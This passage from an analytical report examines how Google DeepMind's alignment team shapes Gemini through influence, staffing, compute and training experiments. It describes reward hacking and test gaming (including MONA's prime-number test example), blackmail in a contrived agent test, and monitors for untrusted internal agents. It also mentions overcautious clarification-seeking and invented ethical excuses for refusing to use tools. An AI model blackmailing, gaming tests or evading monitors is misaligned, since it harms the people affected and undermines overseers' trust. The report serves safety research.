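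| Extra processing before the user sees a response | Hard | Makes every user wait | Shah |
| A safeguard that links the model's internal activity to the software that lets it use tools | Hard | Needs work from many teams on different layers of the system | Shah |
| Turning up an internal concept such as "be ethical" | Hard | Alters highly optimized code that many other teams rely on | Nanda |
| A new model architecture | Very hard | Involves the pretraining and serving teams and nearly everyone else | Nanda |

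The table omits research that only improves someone's understanding of a problem, because Shah said his team was unlikely to use it unless it concerned a core problem. He named one exception. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had worked out how to measure whether monitoring would contain an untrusted model, and this changed how he thinks about the subject. He expected arguments of this kind to become Google's main case that Gemini is safe from misalignment when used internally.

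Nanda said that the people who control a production model want to know whether a safety technique solves a problem they care about, whether it makes the model worse, how much it costs to run, and how hard it is to build into the existing system.

Academic papers often neglect the second question. A filter that wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 legitimate requests would look excellent in most papers. But if each of the Gemini app's 950 million monthly users sent one legitimate request, it would block 950,000 people. ASAT knows which side effects Google checks for, can work directly with the models and can write the code itself. Nanda therefore thinks his team is much better placed than any outsider to get a safety technique into Gemini, and he is surely right on this narrow point.

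By late 2025 Shah thought the main difficulty had moved from finding good ideas to implementing them. Over the previous year or two, his team had increasingly needed people who would "do the obvious thing and land it" instead of looking for the ideal method and writing a paper about it.

### How influence works inside the lab

Nanda described a large company as made up of busy people with delegated powers, each protecting something different. People far down the hierarchy make minor decisions, and important or disputed ones go up to someone senior enough to settle them. Most ASAT researchers never take part in those discussions. A few senior people deal with the rest of the organization, and everyone else supports them by showing that a technique works, making it cheaper or writing the code. Managers accept finished code much more easily than they give up an engineer's time.

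Nanda thinks the senior people succeed by becoming trusted technical advisers. They have to know the subject well and say when a concern is scaremongering, so that colleagues believe them when they raise a real one. He credited Shah with being very influential in this way. Shah is his boss, so the praise may be biased, though it may well be deserved.

Nanda also recommended looking for allies with different motives. Product teams dislike reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by cheating, because it produces bad code. So they may support a system that reads the model's reasoning and catches the cheating. Once that system exists, ASAT can ask for it to look for signs of scheming too, which is a much smaller request than building it from nothing.

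This approach makes ASAT's influence harder to establish. If a product team wanted the monitor anyway, Google might have built it without any alignment researchers. Nanda used to assume that if something would make the company money, someone was already doing it, and if it wouldn't, nobody would allow it. He now considers that "incredibly wrong" because hardly anyone at a company has the job of looking for useful things that nobody is doing. Without a safety team, he thinks, many safety improvements that no one opposes would take a very long time or never happen.

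When Wiblin pressed him on this, Nanda conceded that people do try to fix a problem once it becomes urgent, but said they work in a hurry and use the standard fix, more fine-tuning data. He thinks this often works but would fail for deception. He is therefore mostly claiming that ASAT affects how early and how thoroughly Google deals with a problem. That seems more believable than a claim that ASAT saved Google from disasters, although such influence leaves little evidence that an outsider could check.

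Nanda's best example involves the Frontier Safety Framework. He likes such frameworks because they create "managed crises", in which a test result creates the urgency of an emergency before anyone gets hurt. Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the framework's early warning for cyberattacks, and Nanda said this led to a lot of interest in having good safeguards ready before a later model became dangerous. Shah and Farquhar similarly wrote in July 2026 that the framework was particularly useful for getting probes, a type of misuse detector, into production. Both accounts come from the same team, but they describe a specific mechanism, in which a rule that researchers helped write gave other teams a reason to do work the researchers wanted.

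Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation organization METR, is more pessimistic. According to Wiblin, she thinks many technical people join AI companies hoping to influence big decisions, but this requires building consensus among managers, and they spend their days on research and may not be good at persuading managers. Nanda saw "definitely some truth" in this, but answered that most researchers don't need the skill if a few of their leaders have it. If so, the team's influence would depend on a handful of people and could shrink quickly if they left or lost executives' trust.

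### A researcher who left

Few former staff appear to have publicly disputed these accounts. The main exception is Alex Turner, who resigned in June 2026 after more than two years on the lab's AI safety team, as Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. He left over a contract that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

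In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes trying for several months to prevent that deal or attach conditions to it. He emailed Pichai, Demis Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud about a related issue, Google's sales to US immigration agencies, and got no reply. He organized a petition with about 250 signatures asking Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist and a co-lead of Gemini, to stop any military deal that allowed autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Senior managers assured him that Google wouldn't sign such a deal, but he didn't believe them and wrote a memo explaining why.

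Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and a seven-person review body. The body could only advise, but a yearly report to all of Google's AI staff would list any cases where executives overruled it. Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis on April 1. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, and as far as Turner could tell, they never did. News of the signed contract broke on April 27. Under the contract, the AI "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner considers this wording non-binding, and the contract gives Google no veto over lawful government operations.

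Turner's conclusion contradicts the approach that Shah and Nanda recommend. He asks when taking part in decisions from inside the company would ever work, if it couldn't produce "a single binding provision" in such a clear case. He directs this mainly at Hassabis, who told the biographer who wrote *The Infinity Machine* that he doubted a board set up to oversee the lab would make the right choice in a real crisis. Hassabis had decided it was better to earn Google's trust and help decide safety questions as they came up. Turner replies that a trusted insider faces the same crisis with less transparency and worse incentives, including company shares, friendships at work and a self-image tied to the job.

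None of this concerned the launch of a Gemini model, and the dispute was mostly about weapons and surveillance, which aren't ASAT's field. The political pressure was also extreme, since the government had threatened Anthropic with severe penalties for refusing similar terms. And Turner wasn't one of the few senior people who, according to Nanda, speak for safety to the rest of the company. But he had tried to go through his management chain before writing to Hassabis, and Dean, who had far more leverage than anyone in ASAT, publicly backed Anthropic in court without any visible effect on Google's contract. Both facts count against defending the advisory model by saying that Turner used the wrong route.

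The episode is a case where better information can't change the result, because the two sides mainly disagreed about what Google should be willing to do. It also shows that advice can fail at an earlier stage if nobody has to consider it, as nobody at Google had to assess Turner's proposal before the company signed.

The contract does affect alignment in one respect, because it requires Google to help adjust the model's safety settings and filters when the government asks. Turner also expects classified systems to run without staff trained to look for deception in Gemini's chain of thought. This is his inference, but if he is right, ASAT could get a safeguard into Gemini and then lose it for some of the model's most sensitive uses, through a negotiation that the team had no part in.

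Turner includes some evidence against his own view. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg News saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. So an internal review can apparently, at least sometimes, stop a valuable project at Google.

Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who was still at the lab, also criticized the contract publicly. But no prominent member of ASAT seems to have resigned in protest at a particular Gemini release. At Anthropic, by contrast, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Google DeepMind's alignment researchers may be broadly satisfied, or no Gemini model may have seemed dangerous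 enough to quit over yet. Confidentiality agreements and loyalty to former colleagues could also explain their relative quiet.

### How much weight these accounts deserve

Shah and Nanda have seen the process from the inside, and they are most believable when they admit something unflattering. Shah gains nothing by saying that his team has no veto, that it can't always get more time for tests, or that Google can adopt only a few safety changes at once. Their claims about their own importance deserve more caution. Shah said company safety teams are probably the biggest force for making AI systems technically safe, but Wiblin had asked for his pitch to potential recruits. Interviews also have a selection effect, because a researcher who decided ASAT had no influence would be likely to leave, and interviewers mostly talk to people who stayed.

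Because of confidentiality, the researchers leave out the most useful details. Shah stressed that he was speaking only for himself, and he spoke much more freely than a company would in a statement, but he didn't describe any disputed launch step by step. Turner chose not to quote private conversations without permission, and he told readers to discount his descriptions because they couldn't verify them.

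Both interviews also predate the changes of August 2026, when Hassabis handed day-to-day control of the lab to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports directly to Pichai. Three engineers told Nolan anonymously that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California and that the lab was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said the lab would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. If Shah is right that good decisions depend on having the right people in charge, his description from December 2025 may be out of date. Google was also in a greater hurry by then because Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, so a recommendation to delay further for safety reasons would have come at a bad time.

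## Staffing, reporting lines, and access to models and compute

If advice at Google works through a few trusted people, as Shah and Nanda say, it matters who those people work for and what they can see. In 2024 and 2025 Google moved safety staff closer to the engineers who build Gemini, but in August 2026 it decided to move about 90 people away from those engineers.

Pichai made the first of these moves in April 2024, when he transferred the Responsible AI teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to Google's central Trust and Safety group, where the company was investing more in testing AI. By August 2024, Anca Dragan ran an organization that included both ASAT and the Gemini Safety team.

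Google also coordinates the two kinds of safety work from within post-training. An undated Google DeepMind job advertisement, *Senior Technical Program Manager, AI Safety*, is for a lead coordinator on the program management team for post-training and alignment. This person helps organize Gemini's safety training and testing and manages "a broad portfolio" of AGI safety and alignment research. Program managers usually don't decide what ships, but they know when the next training run starts and who has to approve a new dataset. A research team that learns these things late may have to wait for the next model.

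### Anca Dragan's move to post-training

Dragan went further in the same direction when she became co-lead of Gemini post-training. She changed jobs sometime between August 2024, when she was still leading the safety organization, and December 4, 2025, when Shah mentioned the move while recording an interview with Wiblin.

It's hard to be more exact. In *What to optimize for*, a July 2025 keynote at the machine learning conference ICML, Dragan described her experience as useful "at the heart of frontier AI development", which would fit either job. *Anca Dragan*, a profile from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, lists her as director of AI safety and alignment, but it is undated and may be old. Google released both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro during those sixteen months, so an outsider can't credit or blame her for how either model turned out.

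The optimistic interpretation of Dragan's move is that safety gained a representative among the people who make Google's models. Post-training determines which behavior earns a high score, and Dragan said in her keynote abstract that she had long considered the question of what to optimize deeper and harder than the question of how to optimize it. Google can make only a few safety changes at a time, and a co-lead of post-training helps choose them, whereas a head of safety has to request them.

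The pessimistic interpretation is that ASAT's most senior advocate took on delivery targets. Suppose a change to reinforcement learning makes Gemini noticeably better at coding but its reasoning harder to read. A head of safety could object without having to make up the lost coding performance elsewhere. A co-lead of post-training has to deliver a good coding model, probably within weeks, and her own engineers may have produced the improvement. She might decide differently in the two jobs even if her convictions were the same. For this reason, banks try to keep their risk officers from reporting to the traders whose bets they check.

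The optimistic interpretation seems more convincing for most of ASAT's work, because an ally in post-training can do more to get that work adopted than an independent critic could. The pessimistic interpretation matters when ASAT thinks a model should be delayed, which may be rare but is when independence is most valuable.

Shah's partial answer to this is to put the independent check outside the company. When Wiblin compared AI oversight to the way central banks supervise commercial banks, with expensive experts in constant contact with each firm, Shah told 80,000 Hours that this was "almost exactly the kind of model that I would want". Safety staff could then work closely with developers because outsiders would be responsible for scrutinizing the developers. Shah said that the American and British government AI institutes can already see more of what the companies do than the public can,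 but he wasn't sure that thorough outside audits were politically feasible. Google has already brought its safety staff closer to its developers, although the outside supervision he wants doesn't yet exist.

### The change of leadership

On August 5, 2026, Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day leadership of Google DeepMind. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then its chief technology officer and chief AI architect, took over as senior vice president, according to an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Jeff Dean left Google at the same time to help found a company that automates research.

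The change may have made little difference to how Google developed Gemini. In the announcement, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that the models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while". Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, also said the company was only making an existing arrangement official, as quoted in 赵's *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*, a Chinese-language article based on Bloomberg's reporting. A former employee told Fortune (2026) that staff rarely saw Hassabis in the Gemini area of the London office.

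As chief executive, Hassabis had formal authority over the lab, and Kavukcuoglu was his deputy. If Dragan agreed with Shah that a model shouldn't launch and passed the recommendation up, it could in principle reach Hassabis, who wasn't running Gemini day to day. Kavukcuoglu now heads the lab and is also responsible for Gemini's development and the app that depends on it. He reports to Pichai. Hassabis said he would keep advising Kavukcuoglu, but as an adviser he has no more formal power to hold back a model than Shah does.

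The new leadership also put more emphasis on speed, while Google was behind schedule and its rivals kept moving ahead. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes an executive whose "primary focus" was delivering the "ambitious Gemini roadmap" with "absolute intention and velocity". According to 赵's article, the lab's research resources would shift further toward Gemini.

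ASAT's projects with the Gemini teams fit the new priorities well, and some of them might get more help. But its work on having two AIs debate, or on inferring an agent's goals from experiments, does little for the next model, so an executive looking for people to reassign could easily start with the researchers doing that work. Google hasn't announced any such cut.

### The transfer of the AI Responsibility team

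Three weeks later, Google announced internally that the AI Responsibility team would leave the lab for the global affairs division. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reviewed the email announcing the change, according to *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a summary of her article in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. Blueprint for Free Speech reports that the Journal had also seen discussions on an internal message board. Both summaries rely on the Journal for the staff's objections, so neither independently confirms them. In response to the story, Google disputed the likely effects of the transfer but not the transfer itself.

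The team tests models for weapons risks and studies chatbots' effects on users. Members objected that the move would make their research less independent and limit their view of the Gemini developers' work. They thought this would make it harder to ask the right research questions. DIGITIMES also reported internal concern that the team would be less able to spot cybersecurity threats in new models. Some members asked to transfer to research teams staying in Google DeepMind, but the company refused.

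Google replied that many teams work on safety and that bringing its responsibility teams together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". It didn't promise in that statement that the team would keep its access to unreleased models or have enough computing power to test them. A useful promise would have to be quite specific, for example about timing, because a tester who gets a model two days before launch has access to it but can't do much with the results.

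Pichai's 2024 memo supports the staff's complaint about access, since he moved responsibility researchers into the lab to bring them closer to the models. Google could reasonably answer that its needs have changed, or that testers can work from another division if they get the model early enough. Many outside testers do good work without sharing an office with the developers.

The complaint about independence is less clear-cut. There is a reasonable argument for moving testers away from the executive who has to ship the model they are testing. But the global affairs division lobbies governments, so it has its own reasons to prefer reassuring results. Reporting to that division could make the testers more independent of the Gemini developers while exposing them to influence from the people who defend Google in public. At worst, the testers would lose their close view of the models without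 gaining any independence.

### The safety teams that stayed

The transfer didn't apply to all of Google DeepMind's safety staff. Blueprint for Free Speech says that "research teams" would remain but doesn't name them. ASAT and Gemini Safety were almost certainly among them, since nothing in the coverage suggests either was leaving, and Google advertised jobs in AGI safety and alignment under the DeepMind name that same month.

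This could still affect ASAT, because Google divides the assessment of severe risks among several teams. Shah told 80,000 Hours that another team tested Gemini's ability to persuade people, and that he didn't know much about those tests. If the people testing for weapons risks see a model later than they used to, Google's overall assessment gets worse even if ASAT's own tests are as good as before. ASAT might also hear about a problem too late to help fix it in training.

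Google also placed some safety staff under a policy executive within the lab, though it isn't clear when. Stanford's undated biography *Tom Lue* says that Lue, a lawyer, is Google DeepMind's vice president of frontier AI global affairs and oversees its legal, public policy and "frontier AI safety & governance teams". If this arrangement predates the August transfer, moving safety staff toward policy was less of a change than the headlines suggested. ASAT itself reports through Dragan.

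### Access to unreleased models and data

ASAT's published research shows that its members have much deeper access to Gemini than outsiders do. In one experiment, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team took a version of Gemini that had only been pretrained and ran supervised fine-tuning on it with Gemini's own mixture of training examples. This required an unreleased checkpoint, the post-training data and the computing infrastructure to train the model, so an academic with access only to the finished Gemini could not run the experiment.

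| Kind of access | Evidence that ASAT has it | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased checkpoints | The interpretability team worked on a pretraining-only Gemini, and ASAT's alignment evaluations include tests on checkpoints | How soon ASAT gets a new checkpoint, and whether it has to ask |
| Post-training data | The interpretability team used Gemini's own fine-tuning mixture | Whether ASAT can change the mixture or only copy it |
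| Training infrastructure | The same experiment required it | How much ASAT can use, and whether product teams go first |
| Records of internal use | ASAT builds monitors for AI agents that Google runs internally | How much of the agents' activity its members can read |

Most of this access doesn't let researchers change the Gemini that the public uses. A researcher with a copy of a checkpoint can retrain it in any way she likes, but to change the public model she has to persuade the post-training team to repeat what she did. Her access makes the request much more convincing, because she can show what the change does to the actual model. Having access isn't evidence that anyone agreed to such a request.

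ASAT's access to internal usage data also depends on other teams. Shah told 80,000 Hours that he would treat an AI agent inside Google as a possible untrusted insider. Each agent would have its own identity, separate from that of the employee who started it, and only a few permissions. It would have to request each additional permission separately, with a written justification. A monitor would read the agent's reasoning and send the most suspicious cases to a person.

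Such a system would create the records that ASAT needs to investigate a misbehaving agent. If an agent had lied to get access to some code, investigators could compare its written justification with what it did next. But much of this is infrastructure, and when Shah gave the interview, the security team was hiring the engineers to work on it, who would work closely with ASAT but not belong to it. If Google comes to base its case for safe internal use on this kind of control, as Shah expects, that case will depend on systems that another team builds.

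Staff could probably fill in most of the table's last column quickly, but many of them aren't free to. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reported that researchers at the company wanted to be released from their confidentiality agreements so they could discuss AI risks in public.

### How many people

ASAT had 30 to 50 people in August 2024, when it last published its headcount. Based on the growth rates it gave then, it would have had about 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023. The AI Responsibility team that Google moved in 2026 had about two or three times as many people as ASAT did in 2024.

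ASAT has probably grown since, but Shah said in December 2025 that Google DeepMind was hiring "quite a bit less than Anthropic and OpenAI" for this work. His team had been based in London and was expanding into the San Francisco Bay Area. The lab as a whole was by then split about evenly between the two, so ASAT's London staff were far from about half of the people they needed to persuade.

A count of ASAT's members also leaves out people who do closely related work elsewhere, such as the security engineers working on agents, and it can include people who never work on Gemini. About 30 Google DeepMind employees signed a 2025 position paper on the lab's approach to AGI safety, which indicates how many people were thinking about the subject but not how many were changing Gemini.

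One vacancy can make a visible difference in a team this small. When Shah gave the interview, ASAT was looking for an engineer to test models for dangerous abilities and write the frontier safety report, Google's public account of a model's severe risks. Shah didn't think the report needed much more detail, but he suggested that anyone who disagreed could take the job and spend the time adding it. So how much the public learns about Gemini's risks may depend partly on how much detail one engineer thinks is worth including.

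Salaries are unlikely to be the main constraint. In June 2026 Google (2026) offered $262,000 to $365,000 a year, plus a target bonus of 25% and shares, for a senior scientist to build safety into Gemini's post-training. Fifty people at the middle of that range would cost about $20 million a year before shares, and most of ASAT is presumably less senior. Google could easily pay for several such teams. It is probably harder to find good people and to get the attention of the engineers who have to adopt their work.

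### How much computing power

Shah didn't give a figure for ASAT's computing budget in the interview, and the team's published experiments establish only a low minimum.

Supervised fine-tuning takes little compute compared with pretraining. Training an ordinary language model takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token (fragment of text) it processes, so two training stages of the same model use compute in proportion to their token counts. Suppose pretraining used 10 trillion tokens and a fine-tuning experiment used 1 billion, which are invented but plausible numbers. The experiment would use one ten-thousandth as much compute as pretraining, and ASAT could run a hundred of them with 1% of the pretraining compute. Some reinforcement learning experiments would need far more, because the model has to generate large numbers of responses for the scoring system to grade.

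The interpretability team's experiment shows that ASAT has privileged access to Gemini, but not that it has a lot of compute. Google may give ASAT a large compute budget that it uses for unpublished work. Or it may give ASAT only enough for small experiments, in which case nobody can check whether a promising result holds up over a full post-training run.

Computing power could become more important than headcount if AI systems do much of the research. Shah expects alignment research to keep up with capabilities research if the company is "willing to spend compute on it", because the two are similar enough for the same AI systems to speed up both. He also expects the first fully automated researchers to be expensive to run, perhaps more expensive than human ones. Google would then have to keep deciding how to divide its chips between alignment research and improving Gemini. If ASAT got too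 few, it could fall behind even with excellent ideas and full access to every checkpoint.

### What outside scorecards can add

Scorecards that compare AI companies could pressure Google to publish such figures. Shah's favorite, AI Lab Watch, grades companies on how well they guard against extinction and other severe catastrophes. Zach Stein-Perlman reads their governance documents and safety reports almost sentence by sentence, and Shah guessed that Stein-Perlman spent about half his working time on the project. Shah said he believed at least some of its conclusions, which he usually couldn't say of other scorecards. He hoped companies might eventually compete for a good grade, but he wasn't sure the project was having a useful effect yet.

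Shah would probably not want a scorecard to give much weight to headcount or computing power. He is "deeply sceptical" of grading companies on what they spend, because it rewards them for looking careful. He said a company could claim 1,000 hours of safety work on a model even if contractors had done much of it and nobody had used the results. He would prefer outsiders to judge whether companies test for serious misuse and misalignment, report what they find to governments, and plan for problems they can see coming.

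Wiblin replied that outsiders have to predict how a company will behave when its models are truly dangerous, and that what it is willing to spend now is one of the few things they can observe. Outsiders also find spending easier to judge than the quality of research.

Both arguments apply to ASAT. A big budget wouldn't prove that the team had changed Gemini, for the reasons Shah gives. A very small budget would be more informative, because a team that lacks the resources to test a change properly will struggle to convince a post-training lead that the change won't make the model worse.

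## Experiments on changing Gemini's training

ASAT used its access to unreleased versions of Gemini to find out which stage of training makes the model behave safely or unsafely. The researchers were surprised to find that most of Gemini's safety-related behavior seems to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and that reinforcement learning seems to add little. They published this in *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*. It is the earliest of three 2026 studies that Shah and Farquhar list under deep alignment, the area in which ASAT tries to get changes into production. Shah and Farquhar don't say that any of the three changed a Gemini model that the public uses.

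### Where Gemini's safety behavior comes from

The interpretability team took copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, fine-tuned them on Gemini's own fine-tuning data, and compared them with the production models, which had also gone through the rest of post-training. If RL had made Gemini much safer or much less safe, the fine-tuned copies should have behaved differently from the production models.

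The team tested for several kinds of behavior:

- breaking rules to reach a target when under pressure to perform well
- making the wrong choice in an alignment dilemma, and noticing that the dilemma is a test
- refusing harmless requests that look harmful, and complying with harmful ones
- cheating on a programming task, in which the model has to speed up some code and a script it can't edit times the result
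- various unwanted behaviors in response to 50,000 anonymized prompts from free users of AI Studio, Google's tool for developers

The fine-tuned copies and the production models got very similar scores throughout. Google DeepMind warned that this might not be true of other companies' models or of later versions of Gemini.

Similar scores are weaker evidence than they look, because RL can have effects that cancel out. Suppose that training Gemini to finish coding tasks makes it cheat 10 percentage points more often, and that separate safety training brings the rate back down by 10. The production model would cheat exactly as often as the fine-tuned copy, even though the safety training had helped a lot. To check this, the team would need a version of the model that had RL for ability but none for safety.

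A commenter on the forum LessWrong suggested instead that Google's post-training team might be "just bad at safety RL". In that case the result describes what Google had done with RL up to then rather than what RL can do. Readers also suspected that the tests had missed the behaviors RL changes, and asked how much of the effect came from pretraining alone, which the published comparison doesn't separate from fine-tuning.

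Even with these doubts, the result indicates that whoever chooses the fine-tuning examples influences how safely Gemini behaves, perhaps more than whoever designs the safety rewards in RL. The post-training teams, not ASAT, choose those examples.

The result should also make it easier to persuade those teams. New datasets are among the easier changes to adopt, according to Shah, and fine-tuning takes little compute. If a fine-tuned copy behaves like the production model, ASAT can try a dataset on it and show the post-training team roughly how the dataset would affect the production model. However, RL might remove a newly added trait even though it preserves Gemini's existing ones. The experiment didn't test this because it used only Google's existing mixture. The interpretability team said it planned to try intervening at the fine-tuning stage.

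### Why deleting bad examples often fails

The obvious intervention, deleting the fine-tuning examples that show a bad behavior, works surprisingly badly. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) describes the team's attempt to find out why.

The researchers studied three odd behaviors of Gemini 3 Flash after fine-tuning. When a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong, it expresses negative emotion. When it has to summarize documents dated 2026, it often expresses doubt that the year is 2026. In a highly contrived test where it handles emails and has the chance to blackmail someone, it frequently does so.

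In fine-tuning, another AI model often writes the example responses. The researchers suspected that Gemini picked up its habits from this "teacher". To test this, they took 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, a model without these habits. They fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on these prompts several times, using responses from different teachers. One set was Olmo's original responses, which the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. The other sets came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The prompts stayed the same, so any difference in the results had to come from the responses.

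Gemini 3 Flash was still confused about dates and still blackmailed people when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher, but both behaviors largely went away with Olmo's original responses. The versions taught by Kimi and GLM also tended to resemble their teachers. Negative emotion, however, fell when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts, and the choice of teacher made little difference.

The researchers then looked for the examples responsible. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, either Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date. The researchers tried replacing the responses to these prompts, and they also tried deleting the prompts.

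| The 734 prompts with dates | The other 9,266 prompts | Is the model confused about dates? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | Olmo's responses | Yes |
| Olmo's responses | Gemini's responses | No |
| Deleted | Gemini's responses | Yes, about as much as before |
| Deleted | Olmo's responses | No |

So 7% of the data was enough to create or remove the habit, but deleting that 7% had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail and a set of 540 role-play prompts. The researchers think Gemini blackmails largely because it tends to role-play, and that it learns this tendency from the teacher model.

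The researchers started with seven possible explanations for why filtering fails, and the results count against some of them. Pretraining can't be the whole cause of the date confusion or the blackmail, because the same pretrained model showed neither behavior when it was trained with a different teacher. "Subliminal learning", in which a model picks up its teacher's traits from unrelated data, also looks unlikely, because it depends on the two models having the same starting weights, and Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had different ones.

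Two explanations remain possible. The model may learn the full behavior from mild versions that the filter misses. Or it may infer from all the remaining examples what sort of assistant it is supposed to be, and behave accordingly. If the second explanation is right, deleting the date examples leaves the model to act as it infers Gemini would, whereas replacing them gives it a different behavior to learn. The experiments couldn't settle which explanation is right.

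The researchers also used Olmo's prompts. They hadn't yet tried replacing responses within Gemini's own training mixture, as a post-training team would have to do, so the method might work less well there.

If it does carry over, some apparent influence on Gemini isn't real. An ASAT researcher could persuade the post-training team to delete a batch of flattering responses and still get a model that flatters its users just as much. The choice of teacher would matter much more and could affect several generations of models. Google DeepMind points out that a good behavior is easier to pass on once a teacher has it, perhaps because of RL. A good change to one Gemini model could therefore improve its successors without more work from ASAT, but a bad behavior could also persist.

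Small additions can matter too. Blackmail increased after the researchers gave the model responses from Gemini to just 89 prompts in a safety dataset, less than 1% of the total. A team that adds examples for an unrelated reason could easily affect Gemini's safety by accident.

### Teaching Gemini good traits

ASAT has also tried adding good behavior. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes how the interpretability team tried to give Gemini 3 Flash principles that would still guide it in situations very unlike its training.

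The team began with a short document listing the traits it wanted, then used it to produce two kinds of training data. The first was a collection of invented blog posts, emails, research papers and Reddit threads about a world in which Gemini already had these traits. The model trained on them during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The second was a set of conversations for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses with the relevant trait in its instructions, then revised them in a separate conversation. The team removed the instructions before training so that Gemini 3 Flash would learn to show the trait without being told to.

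The conversations were all single exchanges in which a user asked for difficult advice, and the tests were deliberately different. In one, the model played a therapist while another AI, playing a client with delusions, tried over many turns to get it to agree with the delusions. Others gave the model tools and a reason to break a rule, or threatened its autonomy. In the last, an AI auditor had five turns to make the model act against a particular trait, and could change its approach after each reply.

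Fine-tuning on the conversations improved results on all four tests, with gains ranging from mild to significant. Midtraining helped on most of them, often adding to the gain from fine-tuning. The model's scores for general conversation and coding stayed mostly flat, which should make the data easier to adopt.

These are good results, but the team had trouble getting them. It spent many weeks of staff time on midtraining without success, and the model often became much less capable. The midtrained models also learned to describe the traits before they reliably showed them. They could correctly name important values when asked, but then didn't act on them in a conversation.

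In an early attempt to teach "appropriate agency", the team wrote examples in which the model asked for clarification when a request was vague. Each example was sensible, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?". Because the synthetic data contained no tool use, some versions also got worse at using tools. On one test this could look like good behavior, because a model that can no longer use a tool may make up an ethical reason for not using it.

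The team dealt with these problems by mixing in ordinary fine-tuning data and by building a system that looks for patterns across a whole dataset. An AI model reads batches of examples and lists recurring features, and another step counts how common each one is. The system found, for instance, that many responses opened by validating the user's feelings, which the researchers suspected encouraged the model to go along with delusions. They removed those examples and retrained, but filtering again had only a modest effect. The share of responses with such openings fell from 26% to 20%, and the model was no more or less likely to confirm a delusion.

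The experiment used Gemini's real fine-tuning mixture and checked for side effects, so it is much closer to something Google could adopt than most academic work on the subject. But it left out RL, and the team would still have to show that the traits survive the rest of post-training and do no harm in the many languages and products it didn't test.

### Steering vectors

An earlier attempt to improve Gemini had a customer inside Google but failed. Alex Turner, who later resigned over the Pentagon contract, and Mark Kurzeja described the project in January 2025, after it had ended.

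A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which engineers add to the activations at one layer to change the model's output in a particular way. Turner and Kurzeja trained a steering vector intended to make Gemini more truthful. They used a method called BiDPO, which trains on questions that each have a right and a wrong answer. The training adjusts only the vector, not the model's weights, so that adding the vector makes the right answer more likely and subtracting it makes the wrong answer more likely.

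They used 256 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised the score on other TruthfulQA questions by 16 percentage points, while putting the same 256 questions and answers into the prompt raised it by only 4. A form of fine-tuning that takes little compute raised it slightly more than the vector did, by about 18 points, but it adjusts far more parameters. An internal client with its own use for the method strongly preferred the steered model to one given only written instructions.

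Google then updated Gemini 1.5, and the new version was much better at following instructions and learning from examples in its prompt. The vector still worked, raising the TruthfulQA score from 75% to 92.6%, but putting the examples in the prompt now gave 95%, and the lightweight fine-tuning did at least as well. The internal client tried a new vector on the new model and strongly preferred the written instructions. The project ended because simpler methods now worked better.

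The vector had also seemed to help on another test, HaluEval, where the score on one part rose from 25% to 56%, but the researchers later found that the labels were reversed, so wrong answers counted as right. They also came to doubt that TruthfulQA measured truthfulness at all. Kurzeja and Turner called the result "largely negative", and Turner credited an outside skeptic with predicting it better than he had.

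Steering is also one of the changes Nanda considers hard to put into production, but the team never got to that problem. Other engineers' general improvements to the model removed most of the reason for using steering. The same can happen to any safety method designed around a weakness of the current model.

### MONA and rewards for tests and code

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposed a change to RL called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, even when nobody can detect the hacking.

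Suppose a model has to write ten tests for a program that decides whether a number is prime, and then write the program. An honest model tests a good mixture of numbers, while a cheating model tests only even numbers greater than 2. The correct answer for each of those even numbers is "no", so the cheating model's tests are all correct, but a program that always answers "no" passes them all.

Suppose also that a grader scores any tests the model writes, and that the program's score depends on how many tests it passes. The numbers here are invented.

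| Tests | Score for the tests | Score for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good mixture | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Only even numbers | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

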